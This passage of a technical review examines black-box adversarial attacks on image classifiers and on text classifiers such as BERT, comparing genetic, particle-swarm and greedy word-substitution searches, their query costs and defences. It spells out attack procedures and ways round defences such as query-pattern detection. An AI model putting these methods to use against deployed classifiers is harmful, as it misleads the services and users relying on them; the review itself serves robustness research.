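| SimBA | 75.8% |
| Bandits | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | 2.4% |

A search without gradients avoids one obstacle, but it still has to be good enough to find adversarial images. SimBA uses no gradients, yet it did worse than a single run of the white-box attack, while Bandits, which estimates gradients, did better than 100 runs of that attack. SignHunter failed for a different reason: it searches only the corners of a box inside the L2 limit, so it misses most of the permitted changes.

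### Altered inputs and random defences

Alzantot and colleagues report that GenAttack succeeded against defences that apply transformations with no gradient to the image, including randomised ones. Such transformations include bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make a file smaller. The team believed it was the first successful black-box attack on these defences.

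Lapid and colleagues give figures for similar defences. They applied each one in front of an Inception-v3 network and attacked only pictures that the network still classified correctly. These are QuEry Attack's results at a limit of six levels:

| Defence | CIFAR-10: success | Median queries | ImageNet: success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 428 | 99.5% | 276 |
| JPEG compression, quality 70 | 93.5% | 287 | 99.5% | 311 |
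| Three-bit colour | 96.0% | 72 | 99.5% | 145 |
| Smoothing over a five-pixel window | 99.0% | 6 | 99.5% | 144 |

None of the defences lowered the success rate, and most made the attack faster. Rounding can magnify a change of six levels to 36, which would explain the result for three-bit colour. Smoothing and compression also give the network blurred or damaged pictures unlike those it saw in training, so its correct answers may have been less certain even before the attack.

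A randomised defence makes selection less reliable, because the same picture gets a different score each time. A candidate may score highest by chance, and a genetic algorithm that keeps its best candidate may then preserve the wrong one. Averaging several queries per candidate reduces this noise. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.57, averaging 32 of them reduces it to 0.57 ÷ √32, or about 0.10. GenAttack would then need 160 queries per generation instead of five.

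Randomness therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs, but doesn't remove the adversarial images. That may be enough to protect a service that charges for every query, but stronger randomness also causes more errors on ordinary pictures.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify adversarial images correctly by including them in its training data. Ensemble adversarial training, one of the defences that Alzantot and colleagues attacked successfully, takes these images from attacks on other networks. It protects well against adversarial images that are made on a substitute network and then used on the victim. GenAttack instead uses the victim's own scores to adjust its noise, so it can find weaknesses that the other networks don't share.

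The stronger kind of adversarial training attacks the network itself throughout training and corrects the errors as they appear. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested black-box attacks on nine ImageNet networks with different defences, mostly based on this kind of training. It allowed changes of up to four levels out of 255, about a third of GenAttack's limit. The table covers seven of the networks and compares Square Attack with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks with full access to the network.

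| Network | AutoAttack: success | Square Attack: success |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 8.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% |

The first three networks use ordinary adversarial training, while the last four add more varied data and extensive pretraining. On every network, Square Attack succeeded only 32 to 41% as often as AutoAttack, so these networks have many adversarial images within the limit that queries alone didn't find. Testing a service only with a query-based attack would greatly overestimate its safety.

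Square Attack did about equally well on the two Swin networks, which are transformers, and the two ConvNeXt networks, which are convolutional. Convolutional filters inspired its use of squares, but the squares seem to work on transformers too, at least on networks trained this way.

The effect of adversarial training on Square Attack is less clear. Djilani and colleagues report that the attack's success rate fell from 79% on an ordinary ResNet-50 to 16% on the defended one. Elsewhere they seem to give 79% for the defended network at a limit of 16 levels with twice as many queries, so one of these figures may be a mistake. They did not test a genetic attack, but nothing in the earlier comparisons suggests that one would do much better than Square Attack.

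QuEry Attack's results seem to contradict this. Lapid and colleagues report 93.5% success on a robust WideResNet-50-2 with a limit of six levels and a median of 1,187 queries. AutoAttack fooled Djilani and colleagues' network of the same type, also from the public collection RobustBench, on only 42.9% of pictures with a limit of four levels. The looser limit must explain some of the difference, and QuEry Attack's budget of 126,000 queries may also contribute. But Lapid and colleagues reused the 200 pictures from their earlier tests, which the ordinary networks had classified correctly. They don't say whether the robust network also classified them all correctly. If it didn't, its existing errors would count as successful attacks.

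With enough queries, population-based attacks can do well on robust networks. Roith and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network with consensus-based optimization, using about a million queries per digit, and reduced its accuracy to 88.53%. Square Attack reduced it to 88.25% with the same number of queries, and a standard white-box attack reduced it to 89.62%. The three results are close, and the network still classified nearly nine in ten digits correctly under each attack.

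An attacker who has robust networks can do better than Square Attack by using them as surrogates. The surrogate search that averaged three queries against ordinary networks fooled Swin-L on only 1.3% of pictures when its surrogates were ordinary networks. With robust surrogates, it fooled Swin-L on 12.6%, compared with 8.7% for Square Attack. Publishing robust networks can therefore help attackers fool later ones.

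### Defending against the queries themselves

A service can also try to make its answers less useful to an attacker. Djilani and colleagues describe several such defences. One adds random noise to each query, which disrupts gradient estimates. Another randomises the network's internal values, which protects better than noise on the input and loses little accuracy. A third changes the scores to lead the search in the wrong direction without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures, but it can't do much against a label-only attack.

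Processing the image before it reaches the network can make an attack seven times less effective if the attacker doesn't know about it, but attackers who account for the processing overcome it easily.

Limiting the number of queries does little to protect an ordinary network against untargeted attacks, but it is much more useful against targeted ones. Square Attack's median on ResNet-50 was 11 queries, so a limit of 11 per picture would still let through half of its successful untargeted attacks. The same limit would stop GenAttack's targeted attacks on ImageNet, which typically needed about 11,000 queries.

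A service could instead look for signs of an attack in the series of pictures it receives. Square Attack and GenAttack both send long series of pictures that differ from one another by at most twice the permitted change, which ordinary customers rarely do. The service could store a compact summary of each recent picture and block an account that sends many near-copies. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, so the service would have to compare pictures across all its customers. It would also have to avoid blocking people who innocently send similar pictures, such as consecutive frames of a video.

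## Replacing words with a genetic algorithm

Readers can see every change to a text, and a single badly chosen word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The attacker therefore limits which words may replace which, then searches the possible combinations. If ten words in a short text have four permitted replacements each, there are 5^10 − 1 altered versions, or almost 9.8 million.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), by the group behind GenAttack, uses a genetic algorithm to search these combinations. The attack is targeted and needs score-based access. The group tested it on sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, and on textual entailment, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

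### How a sentence evolves

The attack replaces one word at a time with a procedure called Perturb:

1. It picks a word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. It finds up to eight words with similar meanings.
3. It uses a language model, which estimates how likely a word is in its context, to keep the four that fit best.
4. It queries the victim model with each of the four and keeps the one that gives the target class the highest probability.

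The search for words with similar meanings uses word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Ordinary word vectors place words close together if they appear in similar contexts, so "good" and "bad" can be neighbours. Alzantot and colleagues used vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart, and ruled out any word more than 0.5 away from the word being replaced.

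Suppose a model correctly labels this invented review as negative and gives "positive" a probability of 0.03:

*The plot is terrible, and the film gets even more boring in the second half.*

Perturb picks the word "terrible" to replace, and the language model keeps four candidates. The probability of "positive" is 0.04 with "horrible", 0.03 with "awful", 0.08 with "dreadful" and 0.15 with "horrific", so Perturb chooses "horrific".

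The attack builds its first population by running Perturb on the original repeatedly. This example uses a population of three:

| Candidate | Replacement | Probability of "positive" | Chance of being drawn as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | terrible → horrific | 0.15 | 50% |
| B | film → movie | 0.09 | 30% |
| C | boring → tedious | 0.06 | 20% |

A candidate's fitness is the probability the model assigns to the target class, and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. The best candidate also passes unchanged into the next generation.

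Crossover goes through the sentence word by word, taking each word from either parent with equal probability. A and B differ in only two places, so their child has a one-in-four chance of getting both "horrific" and "movie". It is equally likely to get neither, which reproduces the original. Suppose it gets both, and Perturb then changes "boring" to "tedious":

*The plot is horrific, and the movie gets even more tedious in the second half.*

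If "positive" now has a probability of 0.55, the attack has succeeded. It changed three of the 15 words, or 20%, the most that Alzantot and colleagues allowed in a film review.

The real attack had a population of 60 and ran for at most 20 generations. Each use of Perturb takes up to four queries, so the first population takes up to 240 queries and a full run takes about 4,700, if the attacker saves every score.

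### Results on reviews and sentence pairs

Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 film reviews of up to 100 words and 500 sentence pairs, all of which their models had classified correctly. In each pair, the attack could alter only the second sentence, and had to change the model's answer from "follows" to "contradicts" or the reverse.

| Task | Search | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
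| Film reviews | Genetic algorithm | 97% | 14.7% |
| Film reviews | Greedy replacement | 52% | 19% |
| Textual entailment | Genetic algorithm | 70% | 23% |

Greedy replacement applies Perturb repeatedly to a single text. It did much worse than the genetic algorithm, but it probably also used far fewer queries. In a 100-word review, it reaches the 20% limit after 20 replacements, or about 80 queries, while the genetic algorithm could use almost 60 times as many. Perturb picks words at random, so restarting the greedy method many times would have made the comparison fairer, but the paper doesn't report any restarts.

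Textual entailment was harder because the second sentence averaged only nine words. The attack could change at most 25% of the words, or two in a typical sentence. Alzantot and colleagues left greedy replacement out of this test, saying it never succeeded within the limit. That is hard to believe, since one of their successful examples changes a single word ("runner" to "racer"), a change Perturb could find in one step.

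### Particle swarms and units of meaning

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) changed both the permitted replacements and the search. The replacements come from HowNet, a database that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. One word can replace another if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other.

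This gave an average of 11 to 14 replacements per word, compared with three or four from word vectors or from WordNet, a database of synonyms. But words with the same sememes aren't always synonyms. In one sentence, the permitted replacements for "pie" include "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham".

The search method is particle swarm optimization. It stores the best version of the text that each candidate has reached and the best version found by the whole population. In each round, a candidate may copy words from its own best version and from the population's, then may mutate. Candidates are more likely to copy from their own best version in early rounds, which keeps the population spread out, and from the population's best in later rounds. Mutation becomes less likely as the text moves away from the original, falling from 80% when 10% of the words have changed to 50% when 25% have.

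The chance of copying a particular word is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v)), where v is the word's "velocity". The paper updates it with this formula:

new v = ω × v + (1 − ω) × (match with own best + match with shared best)

Each match is 1 if the words are the same and −1 if they differ, and ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search. If v is 0 and the candidate's word differs from both best versions, then at the start of the search v becomes −0.4 and the chance of copying drops from 50% to 40%. The formula makes a candidate less likely to copy the words it lacks, the opposite of what it is meant to do. The signs in the paper are probably reversed.

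The table shows success rates against BERT, a transformer from 2018, on film-review sentences averaging 17 words.

| Permitted replacements | Greedy | Genetic algorithm | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar word vectors, filtered by a language model | 56.2% | 66.2% | 74.4% |
| WordNet synonyms | 64.6% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| Same sememes | 74.8% | – | 91.2% |

The table omits the genetic algorithm with sememes because the paper's figures for it are almost certainly a copying mistake. They are identical to those for the particle swarm with word vectors on every model and dataset.

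Using sememes instead of word vectors raised the particle swarm's success rate by about 17 percentage points. With word vectors, the particle swarm beat the greedy search by 18 points. The source of substitute words and the search method therefore seem about equally important, but Zang and colleagues didn't give the searches the same number of queries.

### Comparing searches on the same replacements

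*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm with simpler methods, keeping the permitted replacements fixed and counting queries. Beam search tries every permitted replacement at every position, keeps the best eight texts and repeats from each of them. Greedy search does the same but keeps only one text. Word ranking deletes each word in turn to measure how much it affects the model's output, then replaces words in order of importance.

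These are the success rates and average queries per successful attack on BERT, using WordNet synonyms:

| Search | Yelp reviews: success | Queries | Short film reviews: success | Queries | Entailment: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word ranking | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 | 46.7% | 30 |
| Replacing words in random order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 | 46.2% | 11 |
| Greedy search | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 | 49.6% | 19 |
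| Beam search | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 | 52.6% | 49 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 | 52.2% | 250 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 | 51.9% | 975 |

On the two sets of short texts, beam search did as well as the population-based methods with far fewer queries. On the longer Yelp reviews, the genetic algorithm did slightly worse than greedy search despite using more than five times as many queries. The particle swarm did best there, but it needed three times as many queries as beam search.

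The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and permitted replacements, and had a higher success rate in only one. When queries were limited, both population-based methods also fell behind on the Yelp and film reviews.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, meaning that each replacement adds less as others accumulate. Greedy methods tend to work well on such problems because a replacement that is useless alone rarely becomes valuable in combination with others. If so, crossover would find few useful combinations that a greedy search misses.

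The choice of permitted replacements affected success more than the search method did. Beam search fooled BERT on 42.7% of Yelp reviews when it chose replacements with similar word vectors, 67.3% when it used WordNet and 95.6% when it used HowNet. An attack's success rate is therefore weak evidence about its search method unless it is compared with another attack that used the same replacements.

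Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that comparing attacks with different rules had misled people. TextFooler, a word-ranking attack from 2019, had reported higher success than the genetic attack. When both searches followed TextFooler's rules, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1%), so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser rules. But the genetic algorithm used an average of 3,226 queries, compared with 77 for TextFooler.

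### Evolving text with labels only

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes a genetic attack that needs only the predicted label. Like the label-only attacks on images, it starts from an input the model misclassifies and makes it more similar to the original.

The attack first replaces random words with any of their 50 nearest synonyms until the label changes, giving up once it has replaced 30% of the words. It then restores original words one at a time as long as the label stays wrong. Finally, a genetic algorithm with a population of 30 searches for the text most similar to the original. It measures similarity with a separate network that turns each sentence into a vector, so computing fitness takes no queries.

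Mutation first tries to restore one more original word. If the model then classifies the text correctly, mutation tries the word's other synonyms and keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original while still being misclassified. A single mutation can therefore take about 50 queries. The paper doesn't report how many queries the whole attack uses.

The table shows what each stage achieved against BERT. A similarity of 1 means that the network finds no difference in meaning.

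| Stage | Film reviews: words changed | Similarity | Entailment: words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacements | 20.1% | 0.60 | 34.6% | 0.22 |
| After restoring words | 6.0% | 0.80 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| After the genetic algorithm | 3.1% | 0.89 | 16.7% | 0.45 |

On film reviews, restoring words accounted for most of the reduction in changes, though the genetic algorithm halved the number that remained. On sentence pairs, the genetic algorithm produced most of the gain in similarity.

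The full attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90% to 1.1% on film reviews and from 89.1% to 5.2% on entailment. Maheshwary and colleagues claim higher success than earlier attacks that use the model's output scores, but they appear to have copied several of the figures for those attacks from the original papers. For example, the 70% they list for the 2018 genetic attack on entailment comes from a test on a different model.

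### Learning from earlier queries

*A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) reduced the number of queries by learning from previous ones. The attack fits a simple statistical model to every text it has sent, including failures, to predict which words are worth replacing. It also records which direction in the word-vector space lowered the victim model's confidence most, and tries synonyms in that direction first.

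On film reviews, the later attack needed an average of 212 queries, compared with 6,493 for the earlier genetic attack. It reduced BERT's accuracy to 13.6%, compared with 45.7% under the earlier attack, but changed 7.6% of the words instead of 4.9%. Yelp reviews and news articles showed similar reductions in queries and accuracy.

But this 30-fold drop doesn't measure the effect of learning. Li and Yang took the figure of 6,493 from another paper, and it is higher than the original attack's settings should allow, even if the attacker rescores every candidate each generation. They also cut the population to about five and raised the maximum number of generations to about 140. The original population of 60 takes up to 240 queries to create, so the smaller population must account for part of the drop.

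Their test on TextFooler is more informative because they ran both versions themselves. On film reviews, the average number of queries fell from 1,134 to 404, with almost the same accuracy under attack and share of words changed. Ranking words from past queries reduced the average to 430 on its own. But the attacker needs a supply of texts to learn from, so someone who wants to alter only one would benefit much less.

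### GAversary

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) introduced another genetic attack, GAversary. It uses up to four words on either side of a word to choose possible replacements, then keeps the one that moves the victim model's prediction furthest toward the attacker's goal. The first population contains up to five replacements per text.

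Singh and colleagues attacked two small networks, WordCNN and WordLSTM, as well as BERT. They compared GAversary with BAE, which uses BERT to suggest replacements, and A2T, which ranks words using the attacked model's gradients. The table shows each model's accuracy.

| Victim model and texts | No attack | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, film reviews | 76.8% | 27.6% | 44.3% | 5.8% |
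| WordLSTM, film reviews | 77.9% | 25.0% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| BERT, film reviews | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| WordCNN, news | 91.6% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 56.9% |
| WordLSTM, news | 91.6% | 73.5% | 77.5% | 62.1% |
| BERT, news | 95.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |

GAversary performed best in every test, but it changed 20 to 21% of the words in film reviews, compared with 11 to 14% for BAE and A2T. It also used about twice as many queries as BAE and up to eight times as many as A2T.

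GAversary looks weak beside earlier genetic attacks, which Singh and colleagues didn't compare it with. It left accuracy at 73.2%. On the same collection of news articles, the label-only attack from 2020 cut BERT's accuracy to 5.8% while changing about the same share of the words, 12%. Li and Yang's genetic attack cut it to 21.5% with fewer queries (177 against 218), though it changed 20% of the words. The exact networks and permitted replacements differ, but the gap in accuracy is very large.

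It is also unclear how much GAversary evolves. The paper gives the population as 60 in one place and 20 in another. Even 20 candidates with five replacements each would require 100 mutations, and each mutation queries the model several times to compare words. Yet the average attack on WordCNN with film reviews took only 92 queries. Either the attack usually succeeds before any breeding, or the count leaves some queries out.

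All these attacks target classifiers that are old by current standards. Researchers have also applied evolutionary search to prompts for chat models, as Dong and colleagues describe in their 2026 survey.

### Whether the meaning survives

Replacing words to change a model's prediction shows that the model made an error only if the correct answer stays the same. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge the sentiment of 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment. They don't report how often people agreed on unaltered reviews, so some of the remaining 7.7% may be ordinary disagreement between readers.

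The volunteers also compared each altered review with its original, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, about 40% of the way from 1 to 4, though Alzantot and colleagues call this difference small.

Morris and colleagues applied a stricter test to the same attack by asking whether the changes preserve the meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average rating was 2.70, well below the 4 they consider acceptable. In 32% of the altered texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original. These results don't contradict the 92.3% figure, because a review can keep its sentiment even if the details no longer make sense.

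Replacing words sometimes changes the correct answer too. In one TextFooler example, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" becomes a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT switches from positive to negative, and a person might well agree. In an example from Maheshwary and colleagues, "ski resorts" becomes "skating resorts" in only the second sentence of a pair. The second sentence no longer follows from the first, so the model should change its answer, but the attack still counts as a success. In samples of altered text, they report that human evaluators gave the original label to 92% of sentence pairs and 96% of film reviews.

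GAversary has similar problems. It sometimes replaces "the" with "per". All three attacks in that comparison also replaced Melbourne with other Australian cities, which changes the facts of a news story. Singh and colleagues report no human evaluation.

Zang and colleagues also asked workers recruited online to judge the sentiment of unaltered sentences. The workers gave the expected answer for 90% of these, but for only 65.5 to 74.5% of the altered ones, with no significant difference between attacks. Multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its altered sentences that received the expected answer gives a rough rate of valid successes. Against BERT, this reduces the rate from 91% to about 66% for the particle swarm with sememes, and from 66% to about 49% for the 2018 genetic attack.

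They also loosened the genetic attack's rules to allow more replacements. Its success rate against BERT rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of valid texts fell from 74.5% to 56.5%, so the rate of valid successes dropped from 49% to 47%. Against an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, the rate of valid successes rose from 44% to 54%, less than half the rise in the success rate before checking validity.

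Morris and colleagues went the other way and tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. They required replacements to have closer word vectors, the whole text to stay closer to the original, and a grammar checker to find no new errors. TextFooler's success rate against BERT collapsed:

| Texts | Original rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
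| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Entailment, SNLI dataset | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Entailment, MNLI dataset | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word vectors made the most difference. Without it, the success rate on Yelp reviews went back up to 74.6%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 5.8%. The genetic algorithm also had a low success rate under the stricter rules, fooling BERT on 12.0% of short film reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's own search.

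These low figures suggest that most of the very high success rates depended on replacements that people wouldn't accept as equivalent. They don't prove that BERT was robust, because automatic limits this strict probably also reject some good replacements, and an attacker could rewrite a whole sentence without changing its meaning.

### Adversarial training on text

Alzantot and colleagues also tried to defend their sentiment model. They generated 1,000 adversarial reviews, added them to the 25,000 training reviews and retrained the model from scratch. It learned to classify nearly all of the added reviews correctly but was no harder to fool on new ones. They take this to mean that the attack produces very diverse examples. The 1,000 reviews may also have been too few, since they made up only about 4% of the training data.

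Training on many adversarial examples doesn't seem to be enough alone to make a model more robust. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to 9,595 short film reviews and found no significant change in robustness.

Zang and colleagues made an LSTM slightly more robust by adding 692 adversarial examples, or 10% of the original training set, and retraining it. The particle swarm's success rate fell by 2.9 percentage points from 93.8%. When they used only examples they had checked by hand for validity, it fell by 4.3 points. An altered review whose sentiment has changed trains the model on the wrong label, which may explain part of the difference.

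Maheshwary and colleagues report the largest gain. They generated adversarial texts from 10% of the training data, and BERT's accuracy under attack then rose by 15%. They presumably mean percentage points, in which case the attack would still succeed on most texts.

In all four experiments, the researchers generated the adversarial texts before retraining. Generating them throughout training, as the stronger defences for images do, would require a fast attack. The 2018 genetic attack took an average of 43.5 seconds per successful attack on a film review, using one graphics processor. At that speed, one pass through 25,000 training reviews would take more than 12 days.

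## Pixel edits and word edits compared

GenAttack and the 2018 word attack share their two lead authors and run almost the same loop. Both carry the best candidate forward unchanged, pick parents by fitness, mix them position by position and then mutate the child. Most of the differences arise because GenAttack edits pixels and the other attack edits words. Dong and colleagues note that evolution can search prompts and even programs, as long as its operators suit how candidates are represented.

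The settings below are for CIFAR-10 pictures and film reviews.

| | GenAttack | Word attack |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 3,072 noise values | The words of the text, in order |
| First population | Noisy copies of the picture | Copies of the text with one word replaced |
| Choice of parents | Softmax at a low temperature | In proportion to fitness |
| Crossover | Value by value, favouring the fitter parent | Word by word, with equal odds |
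| Mutation | Random noise on about 5% of the values | One word, replaced by the best of up to four |
| Limit | Each value within 0.05 of the original | At most 20% of the words changed |
| If a candidate exceeds the limit | Projection clips it | No repair; a result over the limit is a failure |
| Fitness | Log odds on the target class | Probability of the target class |
| Population | 6 | 60 |
| Queries per child | 1 | Up to 4, or 5 if the attack scores the child again |
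| Longest run | 100,000 queries | 20 generations |

### Blind noise and tested words

GenAttack adds random noise to about 154 values at once, without comparing alternatives, and then uses one query to check whether the child is better. The word attack changes only one word, but it tries up to four substitutes and keeps the one with the highest target probability, so each mutation is a small search. Dong and colleagues use the term "memetic computing" for combining evolutionary search with a local search that improves individual candidates.

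Testing alternatives one by one works better for words than for pixels. Changing one colour value by 13 levels barely moves the score, so the attacker learns very little from the query. Replacing a single word can change the predicted class. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) replaced "tedious" with "wordy" in a film review and cut the probability of the correct class from 99.4% to 40.2%.

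Trying four words and keeping the best finds improvements at the same rate per query as blind mutation would. If each substitute has a 20% chance of raising the score, the best of four raises it 59% of the time, and four blind children would include an improvement just as often. But the word attack discards the other three substitutes immediately, while all four blind children would join the population and could become parents.

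The published mutation step also cannot keep the current word. If all four substitutes lower the target probability, the attack still uses the one that lowers it least. Elitism prevents the attack from losing its best text this way.

### Counting the queries

GenAttack's median on CIFAR-10 was 804 queries. At six queries per generation, one for each candidate, that is 134 generations.

The released code counts only the five new candidates in each generation, but the published median of 804 queries probably includes all six. The attack succeeded on 965 pictures, an odd number, so the median is the count from one actual run. With six candidates, the code's count is always one more than a multiple of five, whereas 804 is a multiple of six. An attacker who saved the best candidate's score could run the same 134 generations with 671 queries.

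The word attack's 60 candidates take up to 240 queries to create, at four per candidate. Each generation then makes 59 children, because the best text needs no replacement:

60 × 4 + 20 × 59 × 4 = 4,960

The published algorithm also queries the fitness of all 60 texts in every generation. This adds 1,200 queries and brings the maximum to 6,160, although the attacker already has these scores from the mutation step. The algorithm also breeds a final batch of children after its last check for success. Reusing the scores and skipping that batch lowers the maximum to 4,724 queries, which the earlier description of this attack gave as "about 4,700".

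These are upper limits, because the attack stops when it succeeds and some words have fewer than four substitutes. Alzantot and colleagues report running times for the word attack but not query counts, so its median query count can't be compared with GenAttack's median of 804.

A full generation of the text attack takes about 40 times as many queries as a generation of the image attack, because its population is ten times larger and trying several words multiplies the queries by another four. GenAttack uses fewer queries per generation but runs many more generations, each of which gains only a little.

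### Projection and semantic drift

GenAttack limits how far each pixel can move from its value in the original picture. With a limit of 0.05, projection keeps a pixel that starts at 0.50 between 0.45 and 0.55, however many times the attack mutates it. If the limit applied to the change from the previous generation's picture instead, 20 steps of 0.05 could turn a black pixel white.

The word attack, as published, measures distance from the previous generation. Its mutation step picks a word in the current text and finds neighbours within a distance of 0.5. If an earlier mutation replaced that word, the new choice is a synonym of a synonym. Two replacements can move the word up to 1.0 from the original, and five up to 2.5.

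Here is an invented example:

- The host was cool.
- The host was cold.
- The host was unfriendly.

Each step is defensible, but together the steps turn a compliment into a complaint. The language model might not detect this, because it checks whether a word fits its context, and all three sentences are good English.

The cap on changed words doesn't prevent drift either. It limits how many words differ from the original, so a word replaced three times still counts as one change. In a nine-word sentence where the attack may change only two words, it can keep searching within the cap mainly by replacing one of those two again.

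Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) identified this problem in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* and changed the attack's rules. Every substitute must be a neighbour of the original word, the language model scores it in the original sentence, and the attack can't replace the same word twice. They also removed the cap on the number of changes, so the attack may change every word. They compare this to an L-infinity limit on an image, since every word can change a little but none can move far from the original.

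They also measured which words could be reached through unlimited chains of replacements. They linked each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its permitted neighbours, then grouped the words that were connected directly or through other words. One group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours, so that one group held about three-quarters of the words that can be replaced.

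A path from "good" to "bad" therefore exists, but an attack would not necessarily follow it. The path may be long, and in 20 generations an attack on a 100-word review would rarely replace the same word more than two or three times. Alzantot and colleagues don't report how often their attack replaced the same word more than once, so it is unclear how many of its successes involved drift.

### How much there is to search

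GenAttack's limit allows each of the 268,203 values in a 299-by-299 colour picture to change by up to 12 whole brightness levels in either direction, which gives 25 options per value, including no change. The number of possible pictures has about 375,000 digits.

The sentences in the entailment test averaged nine words, and the attack could change two of them. With eight synonyms for every word, the count is small enough to do by hand:

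- One word changed: 9 × 8 = 72 variants
- Two words changed: 36 pairs × 8 × 8 = 2,304 variants

That makes 2,376 variants, or 2,377 texts including the original. The number is this small mainly because of the cap. If the attack could change all nine words, Yoo and colleagues' formula, (T + 1)^W − 1 for W words with T substitutes each, would give about 387 million variants.

An attacker could try all 2,376 texts. That would take less than half the queries of a full genetic run and would show whether any permitted edit works. If the language model keeps only four substitutes per word, the number of texts drops to 612. Chaining synonyms, so that a word is replaced twice in a row, would instead raise the number to about 187,000, with up to 72 substitutes per word, though many of the texts would be duplicates.

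The genetic attack failed on 30% of the entailment pairs. Alzantot and colleagues don't describe an exhaustive check, so we can't tell how many of these failures a different search could have avoided.

Results from Yoo and colleagues suggest that a better search wouldn't have helped much. They attacked BERT on the same type of sentence pairs using three sets of permitted replacements, each with its own automatic checks on meaning.

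| Replacements | Greedy: success | Queries | Beam search: success | Queries | Genetic: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 19.8% | 7 | 20.1% | 18 | 20.0% | 78 |
| WordNet | 49.6% | 19 | 52.6% | 49 | 52.2% | 250 |
| HowNet | 87.3% | 77 | 89.4% | 125 | 89.0% | 477 |

As on Yelp reviews, the success rate depended more on which replacements were permitted than on the search method. Changing the permitted replacements moved the rate by about 69 percentage points, while changing the search method moved it by at most three.

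The query counts show that this is because there were very few replacements to search. Greedy search tests every permitted replacement in its first round and needed only seven queries per success, so the sentences it successfully attacked had, on average, no more than about seven permitted replacements across all their words. The genetic algorithm used 78 queries to search this small set.

A large search space isn't necessarily hard to search. GenAttack had a 100% success rate on ImageNet with a median of about 11,000 queries. A larger space contains more adversarial images, and small changes in the score guide the search toward them.

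Long texts have too many variants to test them all. A 100-word review with 20 changes and eight synonyms per word has about 6 × 10^38. Jia and colleagues found a way to check the genetic search without testing each one. Because their rules fix the list of substitutes for each position, they could calculate the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the words permitted there. They then calculated, layer by layer, the range of outputs that the network could produce from anything inside those boxes. If the correct class scores highest even in the worst case, no combination of permitted substitutes can make the network misclassify the text.

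They applied this to a convolutional network that they had trained to make such proofs possible. Under the genetic attack, with 60 candidates and 40 generations, the network still classified 75.0% of 1,000 film reviews correctly. The proof covered 74.2% of the reviews, so the genetic search can have missed a successful attack on at most eight.

That is an impressive result for the search, but this network was probably an easy case. The attack either fooled it by changing a couple of words or failed, so there was little need to find complicated combinations. On an ordinary network of the same type, the figures were 7.9% and 0.1%. The attack was effective there, but the bounds were too loose to show how many of the remaining reviews were also vulnerable. For the specially trained network, computing the proof for the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

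### What crossover keeps

Crossover is useful if it can join changes that help. It can also separate changes that only work together.

Suppose one parent has two changed words that together fool the model, and the other parent has the original words in both places. If the child is equally likely to take each word from either parent, it inherits both changes 25% of the time. It inherits a set of five changes about 3% of the time and a set of ten about once in 1,000 attempts. Elitism preserves the strongest combination, but crossover isn't a good way to pass combinations on.

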